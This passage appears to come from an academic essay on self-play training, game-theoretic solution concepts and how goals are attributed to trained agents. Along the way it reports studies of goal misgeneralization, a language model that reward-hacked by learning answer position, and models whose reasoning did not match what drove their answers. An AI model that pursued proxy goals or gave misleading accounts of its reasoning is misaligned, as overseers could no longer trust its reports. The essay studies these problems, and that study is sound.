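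They also trained the model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%. The self-play model won about 51% to 52% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. They interpret the rise as exploitation of the fixed opponent and the steady self-play rate as a sign of continued learning. The reasoning scores support self-play, but a model that had stopped improving or was cycling could equally produce the steady win rate.

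A model's score can also depend heavily on its opponents. A model trained only on negotiation won 98.6% of its Pig Dice games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 1.1% against models trained on the other two training games.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) declares Nash equilibrium as its solution concept. An attacker writes prompts intended to produce harmful answers, and a defender answers them. A reward model rates each exchange from −1 to 1, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower. The paper proves that a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely, meaning with a rating of at least 0.

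If the defender always has a safe answer available, such as a refusal, it can guarantee a rating of at least 0, so the equilibrium value is at least 0. At equilibrium, no prompt can push the expected rating below that value, because the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt. The guarantee covers only what the reward model rates as safe, and the model could mistakenly give a harmful answer a good rating. The paper acknowledges that an exact equilibrium is difficult to reach in practice. The Go experiments give a reason to test a trained defender against new attackers rather than rely on the theorem.

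*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) uses one network as both a Challenger, which produces instructions, and a Solver, which answers them. Training reduces the sum

Solver's loss + α × Challenger's loss,

where α is a number chosen by the programmer. If the two roles had separate networks, multiplying the Challenger's loss by a positive α would not change its best reply. With shared parameters, improving one role can make the other worse, so α can affect where training settles. It is therefore part of the goal as well as a technical setting. Work on self-play has since turned to generating the games themselves, as in *GameSmith* (2026), which trains on synthesised zero-sum games.

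Nash equilibrium can also be the wrong benchmark when copies of one model play each other. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but copies tend to change together. In the original Hawk–Dove game, two players that both choose dove get 2 each, while the equilibrium, in which each plays hawk or dove with equal probability, gives them 1.5 on average. Both choosing dove is not an equilibrium, because a player that switched to hawk would get 3, but dove is the better choice for two players certain to make the same decision.

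*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested whether language models can use this fact without special training. Thirteen models each chose once, without communicating, after being told that their counterparts were copies of the same model. In two-player games, two frontier models consistently scored above the Nash benchmark, while most models with publicly available weights made only partial gains that varied between games. Performance fell substantially in team games with four or more interchangeable agents, especially when the agents had many possible actions.

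## Attributing an objective to an agent trained against changing opponents

KataGo's developers trained it to win at Go, so it seems natural to say that its objective is to win. People reason the same way about other agents that learn by playing opponents. The inference runs together three things:

- The payoff is the outcome of one encounter, such as a win for a learner against a particular test.
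- The implemented solution concept is the rule for combining payoffs that selection in fact served, such as the average against current opponents.
- The agent's goal, if it has one, is whatever it represents or pursues when it acts.

Ficici's argument is about the gap between the payoff and the solution concept, while a separate machine learning literature covers the gap between what training selects for and what the trained agent pursues. The case below against inferring an agent's goal directly from the payoff is an inference from the two together.

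Saying that an agent was "trained to win" specifies only a payoff. In the four-learner matrix, A scores 9, 9 and 0 on tests t1, t2 and t3, B scores 4 on each, C scores 0, 3 and 9, and D scores 3, 3 and 4. If training rewarded high scores on these tests, the result could be A, B or C, depending on the solution concept. Describing the agent as one that "wants high scores" leaves out how it would trade a high score on one test against a low score on another.

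### Preferences that would match each solution concept

Assume for now that an agent adopts the rule that selected it. If that rule is maximum expected utility, the agent has ordinary preferences over gambles, but only relative to a stated distribution of opponents. It ranks A first when t3 is rare and C first when t3 is common, so a full description of its objective has to include that distribution.

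Under best worst case, the agent has maximin preferences. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a general theory of these in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989). Their decision maker has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and values each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the set contains every distribution over the three tests, this value is the option's worst-case score, and B ranks first. If the set contains a single distribution, the theory reduces to expected utility. If the agent believes only that t3 has a 20% to 60% chance and that the other two tests are equally likely, A is worth 3.6, B is worth 4, C is worth 3 and D is worth 3.2, so B still ranks first. If the range for t3 narrows to 30% to 40%, A is worth 5.4 and ranks first.

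Nash equilibrium is harder to turn into one agent's preferences, because the solution here is an even mixture of A and C. This mixture guarantees 4.5, which neither A nor C does alone. But against the equilibrium mixture of tests, A, C and every mixture of the two do equally well, so an agent facing those tests has no reason to prefer the even split.

In PSRO, the training loop that stores a growing collection of policies, each new policy trains for the highest average payoff against a fixed mixture of opponents, while the collection as a whole moves towards an equilibrium. Saying that each policy aims at equilibrium play therefore attributes a property of the collection to its members. A single network that randomises its own moves could represent the whole mixture, and the description might then fit.

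The Pareto front would give an agent incomplete preferences. The agent would accept a swap only for an option that dominates its current one, so it would trade D for B but would not trade A for B or B for A. John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes such agents as committees whose members each have a veto, and argues that they can avoid being exploited in a series of trades even though no single utility function describes them. In the matrix, each test would correspond to a committee member. The agent's final option depends on its starting one. An agent that starts with A keeps it, and one that starts with D can get no further than B.

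### What selection rewards and what the agent pursues

Nothing so far shows that an agent adopts the rule that selected it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if it optimizes for anything. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for an object that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

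"Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" defines the base objective as the criterion that training uses. If the trained network itself searches through possible actions or plans, its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses in that search. The behavioural objective is the one that the system's behaviour appears to optimize. Any system, even a brick, has a behavioural objective in a trivial sense, because its behaviour perfectly satisfies the objective of behaving exactly as it does.

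Hillis's program used the scores of its sorting networks only to decide which networks to copy. The networks never received their scores as input and did not try to raise them. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner similarly argues that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computation led to it, and that the trained agent need not seek reward.

There is a better case for saying that KataGo aims to win, because its designers built in a search that compares moves using estimates of who will win. But that reason comes from how the program works and would hold however the estimates had been trained. The ring attack then looks like a misjudgement by a program that is trying to win, rather than good evidence of some other goal.

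When a network has learned its goal, several goals may fit the same training. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Pursuing "reach a door" or "reach something red" earns the same reward there. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent might go to a door or to a red object.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs from left to right past enemies to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved it, the agent still avoided the enemies and ran to the end, often missing the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its skill but used it for something other than the rewarded goal. The problem became less frequent as the experimenters randomized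 the coin's position in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that even limited variety in training could be enough to prevent the problem. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere in it.

A recent case has the same structure. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every label was right, but the model learned to pursue the answer's position.

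### One reward under three training criteria

The solution concept can still affect which goal an agent learns. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) kept the reward fixed and varied the criterion. In one of their environments, a simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze, and in most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner. "Go to the corner" is therefore a proxy goal that usually requires the same behaviour as the true goal of reaching the cheese.

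A maze is called distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal does badly on the true one. In coevolutionary terms, such a maze is a test that distinguishes a learner that pursues the cheese from one that pursues the corner. If the test population loses all such tests, selection can no longer favor one learner over the other.

Their first theorem concerns maximizing the average score over a fixed distribution. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most one point in 1% of mazes, so its average is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may therefore produce this mouse. If it is then deployed in mazes where the cheese is never in the corner, its average could be almost a full point below the best possible.

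Under minimax regret, training has to keep the agent's largest regret, or shortfall from the optimal policy, small across all mazes. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole maze, so some policy is optimal in every maze and has a largest regret of 0. A policy whose largest regret is within 0.01 of this loses at most 0.01 in each maze, and therefore at most 0.01 on average for any mix of mazes. The guarantee also requires that training can reach the distinguishing mazes and that the reward is correct there.

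Choosing the policy with the best worst case gives no such protection if some mazes are impossible, because every policy then has the same worst case. In most experimental settings, about 80% of the mazes stored by the worst-case adversary were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even in the ordinary mazes.

The experiments partly supported the theory. Training on random mazes produced corner-seeking mice until about 10% of the mazes were distinguishing. All the regret-based methods avoided this at 1%, and some did so at lower rates. But in a harder environment with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than training on random mazes because its estimates of regret were biased.

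When regret-based training worked, the mouse went to the cheese. Nothing suggests that the mouse's own goal was to minimize its largest regret, so the training criterion influenced which goal it learned but was not itself that goal.

The input encoding also affected which goal the agent learned. In another environment, the proxy goal was to reach a dish that usually held the cheese. The network's input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues encoded the dish only once, training on random mazes was much less likely to produce dish-seeking mice. The payoffs and the solution concept were the same in both versions, so neither can explain the difference.

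### The opponents the agent actually met

One might argue that training against changing opponents defines an objective, namely the agent's average payoff against the opponents it met, weighted by how often it met each one. Those frequencies can be read from a log of the run.

The average score against the opponents met in training is well defined, but training may not have selected for it. In the best-reply cycle on the four-learner matrix, A and C have the same average against the tests met over a long run, yet the program outputs one or the other depending on when it stops. Each selection step used the current opponents, and nothing selected for the average over the whole run. In self-play, the opponents also depend on the agent, so the agent's own behaviour partly produced the distribution that was supposed to define its objective.

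The order of training can also matter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Many of the agents then trained for the same number of steps on a second object. Brown and Young tested 108 agents by placing pairs of objects in new mazes and recording which one each agent reached first.

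Preferences from the earlier stage persisted, even for features that the later goal didn't share. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued the later goal's other feature less than it otherwise would have. In these cases, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences significantly. A list of what an agent met and for how long would be the same for both orders, so it can't determine the agent's goal. The agents were small networks trained in only two stages to choose between objects, so applying the result to agents that meet thousands of evolving opponents is an extrapolation, though those agents seem to have more opportunity for such effects.

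The study also gives some support for attributing goals to trained agents. Brown and Young fitted a score to each object for each agent and used the scores to predict held-out choices. They correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects they had never had to compare in training, even though their reward did not rank those objects.

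### When one strategy is best against everyone

If one learner gets the best available payoff on every test, the ambiguity between solution concepts mostly disappears, so an observer doesn't need to ask which one the selection process served.

An observer can know that an agent satisfies a solution concept without knowing the agent's goal. In CoinRun's training levels, a policy that always reaches the end also always gets the coin, so it is best on every level. It therefore counts as a solution under all the solution concepts, whether it pursues the coin, the end of the level or nothing at all. A perfect sorting network is also best on every test, but few people would say it has the goal of putting numbers in order.

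### Measuring goals from behaviour

Perhaps an observer could ignore training and infer the goal from what the agent does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formal way to do this, defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if it learned that its actions had different effects. For example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. It moves in its chosen direction 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenter began putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that is an agent would start going left once it learned of the change.

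Further experiments can separate what the mouse values from what it uses as a means. For example, the experimenter could stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it finds the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way to get cheese.

By this definition, a policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, since it won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues say that the training process is the agent in such cases, so "it was trained to win" may describe a goal of the training process rather than of the policy. Changing the payoffs and rerunning a coevolutionary algorithm shows how the algorithm adapts, which helps to identify its implemented solution concept, but doesn't reveal a goal in the frozen policy it produced.

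MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how well a goal predicts behaviour. For a single decision, the method has four steps:

1. Choose a utility function that the agent might be maximising.
2. Predict that it picks each option with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where a larger β means more reliable choices.
3. Find the β that best predicts the agent's actual choices.
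4. Take the average log probability of those choices under the prediction, and subtract the log probability under random guessing.

A mouse that heads towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always heads towards it scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

MacDermott and colleagues did not apply the measure to coevolution, but one can calculate it for an agent that picks among the four learners without knowing the test. With the payoff as the utility, the highest possible score is 1.39.

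| Agent's choice | Score if all three tests are equally likely | Score if t1 and t3 are equally likely and t2 never occurs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Always B | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| A or C, half the time each | 0.20 | 0.69 |

An agent's result depends on the odds of the tests, which must be supplied as an input because the payoffs don't determine them. An agent that always picks the best worst case looks almost random, because the measure compares it only with agents that care about averages. A different utility function could fix this. If a 9 is worth no more to the agent than a 5, B has the highest average and the agent scores 1.39. But this treats the agent as a cautious maximiser of averages, which it may not be.

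MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms require running other policies in the environment, and that the result depends on which variables the analyst considers. For example, if the analyst allows a utility function over an agent's own actions, every agent that never randomises counts as perfectly goal-directed towards those actions. The researchers also acknowledge that the measure covers only situations like those observed, so it would not by itself show whether an agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

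Opponents that respond to the agent also make its objective harder to infer. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine two mice competing for one piece of cheese. What each should do depends on what the other does, so an analyst can't predict how a cheese-seeking mouse will behave without assuming something about how both mice reason. Analysts usually assume equilibrium play, as Kenton and colleagues do when several agents are present. An analyst who infers a goal by assuming equilibrium play can't then cite the result as evidence that training produced an equilibrium player.

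Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, but their examples show only that a measurement depends on the analyst's model. Once an analyst has stated the variables, the odds and the assumptions about opponents, other people can check whether a goal predicts behaviour. Problems arise when the analyst leaves these choices unstated. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments can in principle identify a goal if the agent maximises utility perfectly, generalises perfectly, and acts in fully observable environments of the observer's choosing. It considers these assumptions unlikely to hold for language model agents.

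### Choices that would separate the hypotheses

An agent's choices are most informative about its objective when it makes them before it knows which test it will face. Suppose it has to choose among the four learners. If it knows the test in advance, almost every hypothesis predicts that it will choose A against t1 or t2 and C against t3. Its record against known opponents can therefore reveal a fixed habit of playing A, but not which solution concept its preferences match.

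One useful experiment gives A to the agent and offers to exchange it for the same guaranteed score on every test. The table adds two more offers. The predictions follow from the definitions of the preferences, not from published experiments.

| What the agent cares about | Sure score it accepts for A, equal odds | Sure score it accepts for A, 1% chance of t3 | A or C, 70% chance of t3 | Pays a small fee for a secret coin toss between A and C, odds unknown |
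| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average payoff | Above 6 | Above 8.91 | C | No |
| Average, with a 9 worth only as much as a 5 | Above 3.33 | Above 8.75 | C | No |
| Worst case over all tests | Above 0 | Above 0 | No preference | Yes |
| Dominance only | 9 or more | 9 or more | Keeps what it has | No |
| Nothing (a habit of playing A) | None | None | A | No |

(In the row for the cautious agent, scores up to 4 count at face value, and the value of higher scores rises evenly from 4 to 5. In the two columns with a stated chance of t3, t1 and t2 share the remaining probability equally.)

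Changing the odds distinguishes a cautious agent from a worst-case agent, since only the cautious one asks for much more in exchange for A when t3 becomes rare. The coin toss is informative because it raises the guaranteed expected payoff from 0 to 4.5, but its average payoff always lies between those of A and C, so an agent that maximises averages never gains by paying for it. An agent with Gilboa and Schmeidler's preferences might act like a maximiser of averages whenever it trusted the stated odds, and still pay for the toss when it knew nothing about the odds.

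An equilibrium player doesn't have its own row because, in a zero-sum game, it makes the same choices as a worst-case agent that can toss coins privately. The two can choose differently in the aircraft game, which is not zero-sum. At the best equilibrium, the wing player always chooses wing 1. The worst-case agent would choose wing 1 with probability 7/19 and wing 2 otherwise, which guarantees an average of about 4.4 whichever engine is chosen.

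These experiments require an agent that can understand the offers. A language model might, but a Go network has no way to consider a guaranteed score. Asking a language model about its goal is easier but may be unreliable. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* cites a 2026 study by Young of models that received misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, its reasoning acknowledged the hint but its answer did not.

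Every row except the habit also assumes that the agent cares about the payoff, and the CoinRun results give reason to doubt this. Suppose that in a board game, capturing pieces wins against t1 and t2 but loses to t3, which can be beaten only by giving pieces away. Games against t1 and t2 can't show whether the agent wants to win or to capture. Captures against t3 are better evidence that it wants to capture, but a weak player that wants to win might make them too. The experimenter must first establish that the agent can find the sacrifice and recognize that sacrificing wins. If the agent still prefers to capture, its goal is probably to capture pieces.
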